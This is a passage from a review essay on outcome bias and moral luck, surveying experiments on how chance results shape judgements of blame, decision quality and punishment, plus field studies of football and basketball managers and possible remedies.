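| Toymaker and paint | 89% | 83% | 90% | 55% |

Kneer and Machery also asked 121 people about the general principle without first telling them a story. About three quarters agreed that two people who do exactly the same thing are equally blameworthy, even if chance leads to different results. Answers were similar for wrongness and permissibility, but only slightly more than half agreed that both people deserve the same punishment.

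Kneer and Machery conclude that moral luck poses no deep challenge to ethics, because few people hold the belief that creates the conflict. This goes too far. Their results are good evidence about what people think when they compare two cases, but a philosopher who believes that Sally is more to blame need not give up that belief just because most people disagree. The results count more against the view that outcome effects express ordinary moral values, since most people reject the difference in blame once they can see it.

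Punishment is the exception, and a large minority still wanted it to depend on the result. Kneer and Machery don't find this puzzling either, because punishment also has purposes, such as deterrence, that need not depend on how blameworthy someone is. This fits the teaching argument well.

### Beliefs about the risk

Another of Kneer and Machery's studies may help explain why luck affects blame when people see only one case, even though most think it should not. In it, 566 people read about one of the two mothers and estimated how probable an accident had been. The average estimate was 59% among those who read that the child had drowned and 47% among those who read that he was safe. The two groups did not differ significantly in what they thought the mother had known or believed. But those who read about the drowning thought her more negligent, in that they agreed more strongly that she *should*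 have believed an accident was highly probable.

*Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, by Kneer and Skoczeń, examines this explanation in ten experiments with 2,043 participants. In the main story, Ms Russel, a strawberry farmer, houses her workers near a river that flooded two years ago. She paid for flood protection in previous years, but this year she believes there will be no flood and spends the money on the workers' kitchens. In one ending the river stays low, and in the other a downpour that nobody foresaw floods the lodgings and kills a worker and his two children.

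In the first experiment, 169 people each read one of the two endings. Those who read about the flood rated its prior probability higher (d = 0.66) and thought Ms Russel more negligent (0.61) and more blameworthy (0.70). They also thought she deserved much more punishment (1.18).

The researchers then used mediation analysis, a statistical method for estimating how much of an effect passes through an intermediate belief. After they controlled for beliefs about Ms Russel's negligence and about whether she had good reasons to expect no flood, the ending no longer had a significant effect on blame. Beliefs about probability and negligence accounted for only about a third of the ending's effect on punishment, and the other two thirds appeared to come directly from the ending itself.

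These figures need some caution because the method cannot show which judgement people made first. Someone who already blames Ms Russel may justify the blame by saying that she had poor reasons. Asking about her reasons is also close to asking whether she was negligent, so it is not surprising that the answers predict blame.

A better test is to control people's beliefs about the risk and see whether the effect disappears. In a later experiment, another 169 people read the same story with one addition, an expert witness who put the chance of a flood that year at 5%. The table compares this with the other versions of the experiment, using the difference between the flood and no-flood endings in units of Cohen's d:

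| What participants did | Blame | Punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Read one ending | 0.70 | 1.18 |
| Estimated the risk, then read one ending | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Read both possible endings, then learned which one happened | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Read one ending and the expert's figure of 5% | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| Rated two farmers side by side, one for each ending | 0.49 | 0.63 |

The expert's figure removed any significant difference in perceived probability and negligence, and it cut the effect on blame by almost half. In a second story, about a man who speeds through a crossroads to test a repaired car, the same treatment cut the effect on blame by only about a quarter, from 0.52 to 0.40. These experiments suggest that beliefs about the risk explain between a quarter and a half of the effect on blame, much less than the mediation analysis implied.

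The true share could be larger, because more than half of the participants in the flood experiment still put the risk above 5% after reading the expert's figure. Having participants estimate the risk before they learned the ending helped less, and it did not significantly reduce the effect on blame when the two stories were combined.

### Reasonable learning or hindsight bias

Beliefs about the risk could change through rational updating or hindsight bias. The people who read only one ending did not know how likely a flood was, and a flood is some evidence that the risk was high, just as an explosion is evidence about a toaster. Nobes (2023) also found that results affect blame mainly through perceived negligence, but leaves open whether the cause is updating or bias.

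Kneer and Skoczeń argue that the effect of outcomes on judgment is a bias. When 84 people rated two farmers side by side, whose stories ended differently, about 80% gave both the same probability of a flood, to within five percentage points. They infer that people do not think the ending should affect the probability, and that people who see only one ending make a mistake by their own standards when they let it affect their estimate.

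But this comparison is weaker than it looks, because the two farms have identical descriptions and a reader may assume that they face the same risk. A reader who learned something about that risk from a flood at one farm would then apply it to both, and would give both farmers the same figure. The side-by-side ratings show that people expect similar farms to have similar risks, which is compatible with either explanation.

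The experiment with the expert is more informative, because participants who accepted the 5% figure could learn nothing more about the risk from the result. The blame that remained in that experiment is harder to defend as an inference, except among participants who doubted the expert.

All these experiments asked about blame and punishment, and none asked directly how good the decision was. Quinn, Pezzo and colleagues (2018) did ask this in *Does Hindsight Bias Mediate Outcome Bias?* In one of their studies, 121 people read about a social worker who does not report a child's broken arm, and learned either that the parents were abusive or that they were not. Learning the result changed how people rated the decision, but not by changing how likely they thought the abuse was. The study was small and presented on a conference poster, but it suggests that correcting raters' beliefs about probability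 may reduce outcome bias less in ratings of decisions than in blame.

Punishment seems to follow a different rule. *They should have known better*, a pair of studies about a driver, found that most participants assigned high levels of punishment only when the driver was negligent and the outcome was bad. These participants did not condemn a careful driver because of a bad result. Many legal systems similarly require both carelessness and harm for a severe penalty.

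### When the rater knows everything

Suppose a rater of Ms Russel's decision accepts that the risk of a flood was 5% and knows what she knew about the river, the kitchens and the cost of protection. The rater then learns nothing more from the flood about whether she chose well. Leaving the lodgings unprotected at that risk was just as reckless, or just as reasonable, in the year when people died as in the year when the river stayed low.

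The rater may still think that the farmer should compensate the families, or that a penalty would make other farmers more careful. These are reasons to respond to the deaths, and a rater can accept them while giving the decision the same rating in both years. Inferring the quality of a decision from its result makes sense only when the rater doesn't know everything relevant about the decision. Neither defence justifies a lower rating of decision quality when the rater's information is complete. The practical disagreement is therefore mostly about how often raters have complete information, and whether raters with incomplete information give a bad result about the right weight or far too much.

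## How large the effect is in replications and in real decisions

Twenty students rated Baron and Hershey's bypass case. Other researchers later studied outcome bias in many new settings, but Aiyer and colleagues told their journal's reviewers in *Reply to IRSP decision letter* that direct replications by independent teams were missing. Their own replication fills that gap for one story. Evidence from real decisions comes mostly from sport, where chance often decides the result and every match is recorded.

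### One operation and 692 raters

Aiyer and colleagues recruited 707 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, after publicly registering their hypotheses and exclusion rules. They dropped 15 who didn't finish, had poor English, admitted to not taking the survey seriously or guessed its purpose. Each of the remaining 692 read one version of the bypass story, in which either the physician or the patient chose the operation and it either succeeded or failed. Before rating the decision on the original scale from −3 to 3, they had to answer four questions about the story correctly, including how many people die from the operation and whether this one had succeeded.

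| Raters | Decider | After success | After failure | Gap | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baron and Hershey, 20 students | Physician | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Baron and Hershey, 20 students | Patient | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Aiyer and colleagues, 692 adults | Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| Aiyer and colleagues, 692 adults | Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.77 |

Psychologists conventionally call a d of 0.8 large. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a d of 1.10 would mean that, about 78% of the time, a random person who read about a success gave a higher rating than a random person who read about a failure, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The new estimates are far more precise than the old ones, with 95% ranges of 0.94 to 1.26 for the physician and 0.62 to 0.93 for the patient.

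Even after a failure, the average rating stayed above zero, so the typical rater still thought operating was more right than wrong. The ratings also varied much more after a failure. When the physician decided, their standard deviation was 1.55 points after a failure and 0.84 after a success. Some raters probably marked the decision down heavily while others hardly marked it down at all, although success ratings also had less room to vary because they were near the top of the scale.

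The effect is larger than in 1988 partly because some of the students in the 1988 study simply repeated an answer they remembered, which nobody in the replication could do. Aiyer and colleagues also used only one of the original stories, which they acknowledge may be an unusually powerful one. Their comprehension questions may have increased the effect too, since a person who has just had to confirm that the operation failed may take this as a hint that the failure matters.

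Part of the increase arises because Cohen's d measures the gap relative to the spread of the ratings. For the physician, the gap in points grew by half but d doubled, because the new ratings were less scattered than the students'. With the students' spread, the new gap would have given a d of about 0.80. Aiyer and colleagues also estimate a d of 0.90 for all the 1988 cases together, with a range from 0.37 to 1.42. They warn against comparing the two studies closely, because one compares two ratings from each person and the other compares ratings from different people. On this evidence, the effect is sizeable, but we can't safely conclude that it has grown or that the student study understated it by half.

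Participants also explained their ratings, and only 116 of 705 mentioned the result (these counts include most of the people the researchers later dropped). Another 48 raised an ethical concern, usually that the patient should have made the choice himself. Among those who read that the physician had decided, 29 of 175 raised such a concern after a failure and 16 of 177 after a success. The physician had made the patient's choice in both cases, so the higher count after a failure fits Baron and Hershey's suggestion that a bad result reminds people of arguments against a decision. This may also help explain why participants rated the physician's decision lower than the patient's after a failure but nearly the same after a success.

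Three further questions produced smaller differences. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants held the decider *more* responsible after a success (6.01) than after a failure (5.51). This surprised Aiyer and colleagues, because people in a 2008 study by Tostain and Lebreuilly had held a driver more responsible for an unintentional accident when its consequences were severe. Perhaps the participants who read about a successful operation understood "responsible" as "deserving credit". Either way, responsibility is a poor measure of decision quality, as Baron and Hershey had argued about the nurses and the bed rail.

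When the operation succeeded, participants also thought it more likely that most people would have gone ahead with it (4.04 out of 5) than when it failed (3.78). In an unplanned analysis, this belief accounted for about 15% of the result's effect on the rating of the decision, and responsibility accounted for almost none. But participants answered the question about other people after rating the decision, so they may have adjusted their answer to match their rating.

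### Most raters thought the result should count

For the third question, participants rated whether they thought they should take the outcome into account when evaluating the decision, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes). Only 44 of 705, or 6%, chose 1 or 2. In 1988, seven of the eight students Baron and Hershey asked said that results should not count.

This matters for what to call the effect. If only raters who reject the use of results count, as in Baron and Hershey's fourth experiment, the replication shrinks from 692 people to about 44. Those few still rated the decision 1.71 on average after a success and 0.96 after a failure, a d of 0.64. With the dropped participants put back, Aiyer and colleagues found a gap of 0.80 points, with a 95% range from 0.12 to 1.50. The effect is probably real in this group, but it could be anything from trivial to larger than in the full sample.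 (In their discussion, Aiyer and colleagues describe the 44 as people who thought outcomes *were* important, which is the reverse of what they had answered.)

The order of the questions may have inflated the support for using results. Everyone rated the decision, then explained the rating, then said whether results should count. Someone who has just given a physician a lower rating because an operation failed has a motive to say that results should count. The answers also depended on which version people had read, averaging 4.44 after a success and 4.20 after a failure, so they didn't reflect settled principle alone. But the order doesn't fully explain the support, because the students in 1988 also answered this question after rating.

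A more likely reason for the contrast is that those students had rated the same operation twice, once with each result, and could see that the two cases differed only by luck. Kneer and Machery's participants also mostly gave lucky and unlucky people the same rating when they saw both. The participants in the replication saw one story with one ending. Some may also have read "the outcome" as the possible outcomes the physician had to weigh beforehand, which a rater should consider.

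So the 6% probably understates how many people would reject judging by results if they thought about it. But it is a better guide to what people believe while rating a single case than the eight students are. Most raters think they are doing what an evaluator should do, even though they are making a mistake by the analysts' definition of decision quality.

### When the failed operation was the safer one

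A much larger survey, *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), also included the bypass story. It asked 2,058 American adults more than 500 questions in four waves, to build a public dataset for simulating individual people. Each person saw the same version of the story in the first wave and again in the fourth, about four weeks later.

The two versions differed in the operation's risk as well as its result. The death rate was 8% in the version where the operation succeeded and 2% in the version where the patient died. By the calculation used for the 1988 case, the safer operation offers an average of 14.7 years of life, against 13.8 for the riskier one. A rater who judged only what the physician knew should therefore have given the failed decision the higher rating.

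People did the opposite, rating the successful decision 1.66 and the failed one 0.88 in the first wave, and 1.64 and 1.04 in the fourth. If the two groups were about the same size, the test statistics imply a d of roughly 0.60 in the first wave and 0.49 in the fourth.

These values are lower than in the replication, but the result may have had just as much influence. The difference in risk should have moved the ratings in the opposite direction, so the gap of 0.78 points is what remained after any such effect. It is hard to know how large that effect was, because nobody saw both figures, and a person who reads only that 2% of patients die may not consider the operation especially safe. To separate the influence of the risk from that of the result, the researchers would have needed one version in which the safer operation succeeded and another in which the riskier operation failed.

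A rater could reasonably learn more from the death in the "safer" version, because a death is more surprising when the stated risk is lower, but few people are likely to have reasoned this way. The rater would have to suspect that the physician may have operated on an unsuitable patient, and nothing in the story hints at that. If 30% of unsuitable patients die, a death is 15 times as likely with an unsuitable patient as with an ordinary one when the ordinary risk is 2%, but less than four times as likely when the ordinary risk is 8%.

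The gap between the groups lasted for weeks, though it had narrowed by about a quarter by the fourth wave. That wave isn't an independent replication, because the same people answered the same question.

### Investments and manuscripts

Survey raters have nothing at stake, and might take more care with their own money or their professional judgement. Aiyer and colleagues describe two experiments relevant to this possibility.

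In the first, by König-Kersting and colleagues (2021), the results of risky investments affected how much people trusted a financial agent, even though chance alone determined those results. This resembles Baron and Hershey's card game with another student. When results are random, people can't tell from a loss whether the agent is bad at picking investments. At most, they can learn how much risk the agent took, if they don't already know.

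In the second, Emerson and colleagues (2010) sent peer reviewers forged manuscripts that were identical except for their results. Reviewers favoured publication more often when the study had found an effect. They were experts doing their usual work, which makes the finding more troubling than another survey of students. But recommendations to publish aren't ratings of a study's design. A reviewer could think both versions equally sound and still believe that a positive finding would be more useful to readers.

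### Lucky footballers

Football journalists routinely rate every player after a match, which is closer to an ordinary performance review. A knockout match that ends in a draw may go to a penalty shoot-out, in which the teams take turns shooting from the penalty spot. Earlier research suggests that winning a shoot-out is unrelated to how well a team played during the match.

Kausel, Rodríguez and Ventura (2019), in *Outcome Bias in Subjective Ratings of Performance*, analyzed reporters' ratings of 1,157 players in 43 matches that went to penalties. Reporters gave higher ratings to players on the side that won the shoot-out. This was true even among players who took no part in the shoot-out, so reporters weren't simply rewarding those who had scored or saved a penalty. The difference also appeared when ratings of the same player were compared across matches, so it can't be explained by better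 players being on the winning sides.

It remains unclear what a reporter's mark measures. The mark has no official definition, and some reporters may think that everyone in a team that reaches the final deserves an extra half point. That would be an outcome effect, but it would reflect their view of what the mark is for, much like the view of the participants who told Aiyer and colleagues that results should count.

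Gauriot and Page (2019), in *Fooled by Performance Randomness*, studied luck in more than 13,000 shots that hit the goalpost, where a tiny difference in the ball's path decides whether it goes in. According to The Conversation's *Skill vs luck*, the ball stayed out in 10,679 cases, which leaves about 2,400 goals. Gauriot and Page compared the scorers with players who had hit the post from a similar place on the pitch and missed.

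Page told the University of Technology Sydney (2019) that the two groups performed equally well on average. But the scorers got significantly more playing time in the next match, and higher ratings from both journalists and fans. The advantage was greater when the goal had been critical to the match result. It was also greater for up-and-coming players than for established ones. Perhaps managers who know little about a player rely more on whatever evidence they have, even though a shot that goes in off the post is no better evidence of talent than one that bounces out.

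A goal helps the team, so a fan who gives the scorer a higher mark may be thanking him for it. Gratitude is a less likely explanation for the extra playing time, since a manager who wants to win the next match should choose whoever is likely to play best. Some managers may think that scoring makes a player more confident. If they are right, the luck would have a real effect on the next match, and they would be right to respond to it.

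### Basketball coaches after a one-point game

Basketball coaches also have to judge their own decisions when they choose, after each game, whether to keep the same five starting players. A heavy defeat is a good reason to reconsider. A one-point defeat is almost exactly the same evidence about the team's quality as a one-point victory, so a coach who is learning only about quality should respond to both in nearly the same way.

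Lars Lefgren, Brennan Platt and Joseph Price tested this in *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked* (2015), using data on professional basketball coaches in the NBA. Price reports in Behavioral Scientist's *The Blame Game* that, across more than 20,000 games, coaches were 17% more likely to change the starting line-up after a close loss than after a close win. The probability of a change falls as the result moves from a heavy defeat towards a large victory, with a sudden drop between losing by one point and winning by one. Teams that narrowly lost and teams that narrowly won had won nearly the same share of their previous five games, and they went on to win nearly the same share of their next five.

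A second test used free throws, the unopposed shots that a team receives after certain fouls. Teams take about 25 per game and make about 75% of them. A coach has little control over how accurately the opposing team shoots them, and betting markets can't predict which team will shoot them better on a given night. Yet free-throw accuracy can decide a game. In February 2010, the Detroit Pistons made 10 of 22 free throws and the Los Angeles Clippers made 22 of 24. Price estimates that this moved the score ten points in the Clippers' favor, and Detroit lost by six.

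If the opponents made 80% of their free throws instead of 70%, the coach was about half a percentage point more likely to change the line-up for the next game. This effect is small, given that the extra free throws are worth about two and a half points in an average game. It is still good evidence, because it doesn't depend on narrow winners and narrow losers being equally good.

An earlier version of the study, by Lefgren, Platt and Price (2011), found the same pattern among professional coaches in American football. *Replication* (2023), by Meier and colleagues, confirmed the NBA result and extended it to women's professional basketball, college basketball and the NFL, the top American football league. In some instances the bias had weakened over time, so the figure of 17% may be too high for coaches today.

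A coach may change a line-up for reasons other than thinking the last one was wrong. After a defeat, the owner and the fans want a response, and a coach who fears for his job may provide one. But the three economists estimated that hasty adjustments lose each team about one extra game per season, according to BYU News' *Moral victories might spare you losing again*. They also found that coaches changed too little after close wins, particularly in games they had been expected to win easily. Pressure from fans could explain that too, since few people demand changes after a victory.

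*When and Why Do Supervisors’ Evaluations Overweight Subordinates’ Performance Outcomes?* (Ferguson, 2025) avoids part of this problem by using coaches' own assessments of their players. It compares professional footballers after narrow wins and narrow losses. Coaches gave sharply lower ratings after a narrow loss, and player turnover tripled. Of the sports studies, this is the closest to a supervisor reviewing an employee, but the ratings cover a player's whole performance, of which decisions are only a part.

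### Dismissing a manager for bad luck

More is at stake when a football club decides whether to dismiss its manager. To find out whether luck influences that decision, a researcher needs a measure of how well the team played that doesn't depend on the score. Analysts use expected goals, which give each shot a probability of going in, based on thousands of earlier shots from similar positions and situations.

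Analysts can then turn expected goals into expected points, counting three points for a win and one for a draw. Suppose a team's chances in a match were worth two goals and its opponent's were worth one. If goals arrive at random at those average rates (a Poisson distribution), the team would win about 61% of such matches, draw 21% and lose 18%. Its performance was worth 3 × 0.61 + 0.21, or about 2.0 points. If the team lost, its manager was mostly unlucky.

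van Ours (2025), in *For What It’s Worth*, applied this measure to the top divisions of England, France, Germany, Italy and Spain over eight seasons. His statistical model estimated how the chance of a manager's replacement depended on the actual points from the last three matches, the expected points from those matches, and how far the team's results over the season had fallen short of what bookmakers' odds implied. If clubs judged only performance, actual points should have made no difference once the other two were known. In all five leagues, clubs were significantly more likely to replace a manager after earning fewer points. Recent expected points had a significant effect only in Germany, though van Ours notes that the bookmakers' odds probably already took recent performance into account.

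Clubs replaced managers 264 times in the seasons he studied. In 223 cases (84%), the team had earned no more points from its last three matches than expected from its chances. If luck had played no part, the share should have been closer to half.

Expected goals are an imperfect measure of luck because they treat every player as average. A team with poor strikers will keep scoring fewer goals than expected, and a manager who keeps choosing those strikers is partly to blame. In *Outcome Bias Under Pressure*, Jedelhauser, Flepp and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by measuring luck with injuries to opponents' players, which make a match easier but aren't the manager's doing. They too found that luck significantly affected dismissals.

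None of this proves that the people who run clubs misjudge their managers. Van Ours suggests that they may understand expected goals but have to satisfy supporters and others who look only at results. In that case, luck has distorted the supporters' judgement, and the board is just responding to that judgement.

A team's results after its manager is dismissed can make the dismissal look wise. Among clubs whose recent results had been no better than their chances deserved, the team earned between 0.24 and 0.42 more points per match under the new manager, depending on the league. Van Ours attributes this to regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually bad run to be followed by a more normal one. Flepp and Franck (2021) had already found that teams recovered from a run of bad luck whether or not the club changed its manager. A board that judges the decision by the next ten matches will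 therefore usually conclude that it was right, and will be more willing to dismiss the next unlucky manager.

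## What makes the effect larger or smaller

In an experiment reported in *Understanding Outcome Bias* (Brownback and Kuhn, 2019), raters knew exactly how much effort someone had made, and then a die decided the result. This design rules out the argument that results are the best evidence the raters had. A football club that dismisses an unlucky manager can make that argument, because outsiders rarely see how well he does his job.

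### Punishment by die roll

The researchers divided 266 students at two American universities into principals and agents, who met a new anonymous partner in each of 13 rounds. The principal won $6 if a die landed on one of her winning numbers. She started with one, and the agent could buy her up to four more at 50 cents each out of his own $13. She always learned how many he had bought. She could then punish him by taking away up to $4, paying 25 cents for each dollar she took.

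In the basic version, the principal also saw the die roll before she chose a punishment. The roll gave her no further information about the agent's effort, yet the average punishment was about $1.50 after a loss and $0.50 after a win. Part of that gap is reasonable, because principals won more often when their agents had bought more numbers. But even among agents who had bought equally many, a win reduced the punishment by 67 cents. Each extra number reduced it by 36 cents, so a lucky roll helped an agent as much as buying nearly two more numbers.

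In another version, the principal chose the punishment before she saw the die. Each extra number then saved the agent 57 cents, 58% more than when she saw the die first. Brownback and Kuhn write in their introduction that punishments became twice as responsive to effort, which overstates the result. The increase was only marginally significant (p = 0.08, or 0.13 by a more cautious method). Hiding the die kept luck out of the punishments, but it is less certain that it made principals respond more to effort.

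Punishing an agent who had already bought all four numbers was also somewhat counterproductive. An extra dollar of punishment led him to buy 0.19 fewer in the next round, whereas it led an agent who had bought fewer than four to buy 0.12 more.

### Choosing whether to look

A third version let principals decide for themselves whether to see the die before punishing. They would see it at the end of the round anyway, so looking away cost them nothing but a short wait. About 90% looked when it was free, and 30% looked even when they had to pay 25 cents. (Oddly, only 70% looked when the researchers offered to pay *them* 25 cents.)

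Principals looked at the result most often when the agent had bought no numbers or all four, which is when the result was easiest to predict. Simple curiosity therefore doesn't explain this behavior well. Brownback and Kuhn suspect that the principals wanted to use the result to justify a harsh or lenient punishment.

Looking at the result is a mistake by the principals' own standards only if they think luck shouldn't count. Most participants in the replication of the bypass study thought results *should* count, and a principal who agreed had no reason to look away. Either way, raters who are free to avoid the result probably won't. Having the choice also didn't make principals more careful about effort. In this version, each extra number saved the agent just 7 cents, for reasons that remain unclear.

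### Agents who show their good luck

Agents understood the bias better than principals did. In a fourth version, the agent saw the die first and decided whether the principal would see it before punishing him. Agents showed 85% of wins but 46% of losses. When there was money at stake, 64% paid 25 cents to show a win, and 40% gave up a 25-cent payment to keep a loss hidden. Most said afterwards that they had expected good luck to reduce the punishment.

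Agents were right to pay to show a win, which saved them about 44 cents compared with hiding it. Paying to hide a loss was less worthwhile, because principals who saw the loss punished the agent by only about 10 cents more, and the difference was not significant. The principals did not know that the agent controlled what they saw, but they may have assumed a loss when they saw no outcome.

### Third parties and their beliefs

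Principals who lost had just missed out on $6, so perhaps they were only venting their disappointment. To check, Brownback and Kuhn asked 99 people recruited online to punish agents at their own expense, although they had no stake in the die. The table compares them with the principals:

| Who punished | Did they see the die first? | Effect of a win on punishment | Effect of each number the agent bought |
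|---|---|---|---|
| Principals | Yes | −$0.67 | −$0.36 |
| Principals | No | None | −$0.57 |
| Principals | If they chose to | −$0.29 | −$0.07 |
| Third parties | Yes | −$0.28 | −$0.20 |

The third parties punished less than the principals overall, but they were almost as sensitive to luck relative to effort. A win counted as much as about 1.4 extra numbers for the third parties and 1.9 for the principals. When other third parties could choose whether to look, 72% did so for free and 22% paid. An organization is therefore unlikely to eliminate the bias by handing its reviews to neutral outsiders.

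To look for the cause, the researchers showed another 100 people single rounds from the game and asked them to guess how many numbers each agent had bought on average over all 13 rounds. A guess within 0.1 of the actual average could earn a dollar. People guessed 0.16 numbers higher if the principal had won the round they saw, even though they also saw how many numbers the agent had bought in that round. They seem to have believed that lucky agents were generally more generous, which is close to Baron and Hershey's suggestion that people treat luck as a personal quality.

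Brownback and Kuhn conclude that mistaken beliefs about the agent contribute to outcome bias, but in their data these beliefs seem to be a fairly small part of the cause. Each number that people saw an agent buy raised their guess by 0.46, and a win had about a third as much effect. In the third parties' punishments, a win had as much effect as 1.4 numbers. If people punished only according to what they thought of the agent's character, a win should be worth about as many numbers in the punishments as in the guesses. These beliefs might account for a quarter of the bias, although the comparison is rough because different people did the guessing and the punishing.

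The rest could come from a habit of relying on results even when better evidence is available, as Baron and Hershey suspected. Brownback (2025), in *Outcome bias*, registered a follow-up experiment on whether how chance is presented to the players changes effort and punishment.

### Two cases side by side

Most of Kneer and Machery's participants gave a lucky and an unlucky mother the same rating when they read about both, which suggests that comparing cases reduces outcome bias. In *Overcoming the outcome bias*, Sezer, Zhang and colleagues (2016) also expected comparison to reduce the bias, but found in five experiments that comparison increased it.

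Participants judged someone who had acted fairly but caused a bad result, someone who had acted selfishly but caused a good one, or both together. Those who saw both gave more weight to the results than those who saw only one. They also relied less on intentions when they rewarded or punished the two people and when they judged how valuable it would be to deal with them again. The same thing happened when people recommended how to divide funds between investment managers.

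The two findings are compatible because the comparisons differ. The mothers in Kneer and Machery's study differed only in their luck. The people in the later experiments differed in both intentions and results, and the person who behaved worse got the better result. Results may be easier to compare than intentions. So a side-by-side comparison helps when only luck differs, which is seldom true of two runs by an AI agent.

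In their last experiment, Sezer and colleagues drew participants' attention to intentions before revealing the results. This reduced outcome bias among people who were comparing two cases, which suggests that the comparison had made intentions harder to attend to. Brownback and Kuhn mention an experiment by Blount (1995) in which results mattered less when people could compare one person's intentions with those of others.

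Francesca Gino is one of the paper's four authors, so it matters who handled the data. According to Many Co-Authors, a website created by six of her collaborators, Harvard placed her on leave in 2023 and asked journals to retract four of her articles over concerns about data tampering. Gino denied wrongdoing and sued the university. Her three co-authors on this paper state on the same site that Sezer and Zhang collected and analyzed all the data, and that nobody else had access to it. That removes the worry about Gino, but the result was unexpected and still needs an independent replication.

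### Wrongdoing that happens to be harmless

The evidence is weaker for ethical judgements. *No harm, no foul* (Gino, Moore and Bazerman, 2008) reports six studies in which people condemned the same questionable behaviour more strongly when it happened to cause harm, even if they had considered it acceptable before learning its consequences. The paper also reports that a rational, analytic frame of mind can override the effect.

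*Nameless + harmless = blameless* (Gino, Shu and Bazerman, 2010) studied whether people judge wrongdoing differently when it does harm and when they can identify the victim. *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* (Li, Moore and colleagues, 2025) could not reproduce the outcome bias reported in Study 2. Bazerman, who co-wrote both papers, writes of the 2010 paper on Many Co-Authors that he has "lost faith in the paper's claims." He also says that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all five studies and that he never had the raw data.

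None of this refutes the 2008 paper, which reports different studies. It also doesn't weaken the general finding that results affect moral judgement, because Kneer and Machery found that independently. But the claim that analytic thinking overrides the effect needs better support, since the students in Baron and Hershey's fourth experiment were influenced by results even though they thought results should not be used.

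### Outside forces

People might not blame deciders for bad luck if they recognized the role of outside forces. *Perceiving outcomes as determined by external forces* (Savani and King, 2015) reports three experiments that tested this idea. In the first, people who viewed a person's interactions with the world as a series of events showed less outcome bias on a medical decision than people who viewed them as actions or choices. In the other two, participants who recalled past events before judging a risky decision or an ethical question showed less bias than those who recalled past actions or choices.

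Such an indirect prompt is unlikely to have a large effect, because people still show the bias in other experiments where the result obviously depends on something nobody controls, such as a fair roulette wheel or a die.

In Mowen's *Consumer Evaluations of Decision Makers When Process Conflicts with Outcome*, the outcome depended on the weather, which is just as clearly beyond anyone's control. Participants imagined living below a dam whose manager had decided to hold back water. In one of the two studies, releasing the water early would certainly have flooded 300 homes. Holding it back would flood 600 if heavy rain came and none if it stayed dry, so holding it back would flood fewer homes on average whenever the chance of heavy rain was below 50%. Mowen varied the forecast and, separately, whether it rained, and found strong evidence of outcome bias.

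Perhaps people can know that chance decided a result without thinking about it while they rate the decision. That would reconcile these findings with Savani and King's and mean that raters need to think about the role of luck, not just be told about it.

### Experience and status

Experienced people also show outcome bias. Professional basketball coaches change their line-ups after narrow defeats, and *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked* shows that they react to a loss even when they were expected to lose. Expert peer reviewers favoured forged manuscripts that reported an effect. But these studies didn't compare experts with novices on the same decision, or senior raters with junior ones, so experts might still be less biased than other people.

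There is slightly more evidence about the status of the person being judged. Up-and-coming footballers benefited more than established ones when a shot went in off the post. The decider's role can matter too, since the bypass result affected ratings of the physician more than those of the patient. *Gender Criteria Gap in Evaluation* (Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh, 2026) investigates whether people also use different criteria for male and female leaders.

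### Deciders who expect to care about the result

People also use results to judge their own decisions, and they may expect to do so. In *Prospective Outcome Bias*, Lewis and Simmons (2020) asked participants to imagine holding either 60 or 30 of the 100 tickets in a raffle for a $200 gift card, and then buying ten more for $10. The purchase was good in both cases because it raised the chance of winning by ten percentage points, worth $20 on average.

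The winning number was always 50, so participants with 60 tickets won and those with 30 lost. The extra tickets did not change whether anyone won, but the winners still rated the purchase more highly than the losers did. Lewis and Simmons argue that the effect is much stronger for costly decisions like this one than for decisions that cost nothing, because people feel more need to justify an expense.

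If people expect to feel better about an expense that precedes a success, they should be more willing to spend money when success is already likely. Lewis and Simmons express this as a weighted average, in which w is the weight on the expected final position:

Willingness to pay = (1 − w) × (gain in expected value) + w × (final expected value)

Suppose the prize is $10 and w is 0.2. Raising the chance of winning from 10% to 20% adds $1 of expected value and brings the total to $2, so the person would pay 0.8 × $1 + 0.2 × $2 = $1.20. Raising it from 80% to 90% also adds $1 but brings the total to $9, so they would pay $2.60. Someone who cared only about the improvement would pay the same in both cases.

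The researchers first predicted that people would try hardest to improve poor chances, but a pilot study contradicted this, and further experiments supported the new theory. In one of them, the more outcome bias people expected to show, the more they preferred improving high chances to improving low ones. Outcome bias can therefore distort a decision before the result is known. Hiding results from outside raters wouldn't fully prevent this, because people usually find out how their own choices turned out.

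The effect can also reverse. Boles and Messick reported a "reverse outcome bias" in 1995 and linked it to people judging a result against several reference points. A loss may look like a success if the rejected option would have lost more. Similarly, Baron and Hershey's students thought less of a man's choice to take a safe $200 because the wheel would have paid him $300.

### Rating before the result

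The most direct remedy is to collect the rating before the rater learns the result. König-Kersting and colleagues tested this in *Good decision vs. good results* (2020). In the first of their investment experiments, a student invested some of another student's 100 points in an asset that had a one-in-three chance of a 250% profit and otherwise lost the whole stake. The owner of the points then chose a reward of 0 to 100 points for the investor.

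| When the owner chose the reward | Average reward if the investment succeeded | Average reward if it failed |
|---|---|---|
| After learning the result | 28.8 | 10.5 |
| Before learning the result | 18.7 | 18.9 |

The study in the second row included a group that judged the decision without knowing the result, which the bypass studies lacked. Success raised the reward by about 10 points and failure lowered it by about 8. In a second experiment, 297 adults rated their satisfaction with an adviser's decision, and success again moved the ratings more than failure did. In Baron and Hershey's two equally good tests, by contrast, the gap seemed to come mainly from failures. Correcting only the ratings of failures would have left at least half of the distortion in the rewards.

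Rating a decision before the result is known helps only if raters can't revise the rating afterward, because the result can influence the revision. Kneer and Skoczeń's participants estimated the risk of a flood before they learned the outcome, and the outcome still had a substantial effect on blame.

Agreeing on a standard in advance does not remove outcome bias either. In a third experiment by König-Kersting and colleagues, clients first told an adviser how much risk they wanted. They later saw their request, the investment and the result together, and rated their satisfaction with the decision. On a scale where zero is neutral, the average rating was 1.1 when the adviser had ignored the request and got lucky, and 0.6 when the adviser had followed it and lost.

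### Instructions, explanations and reconstruction

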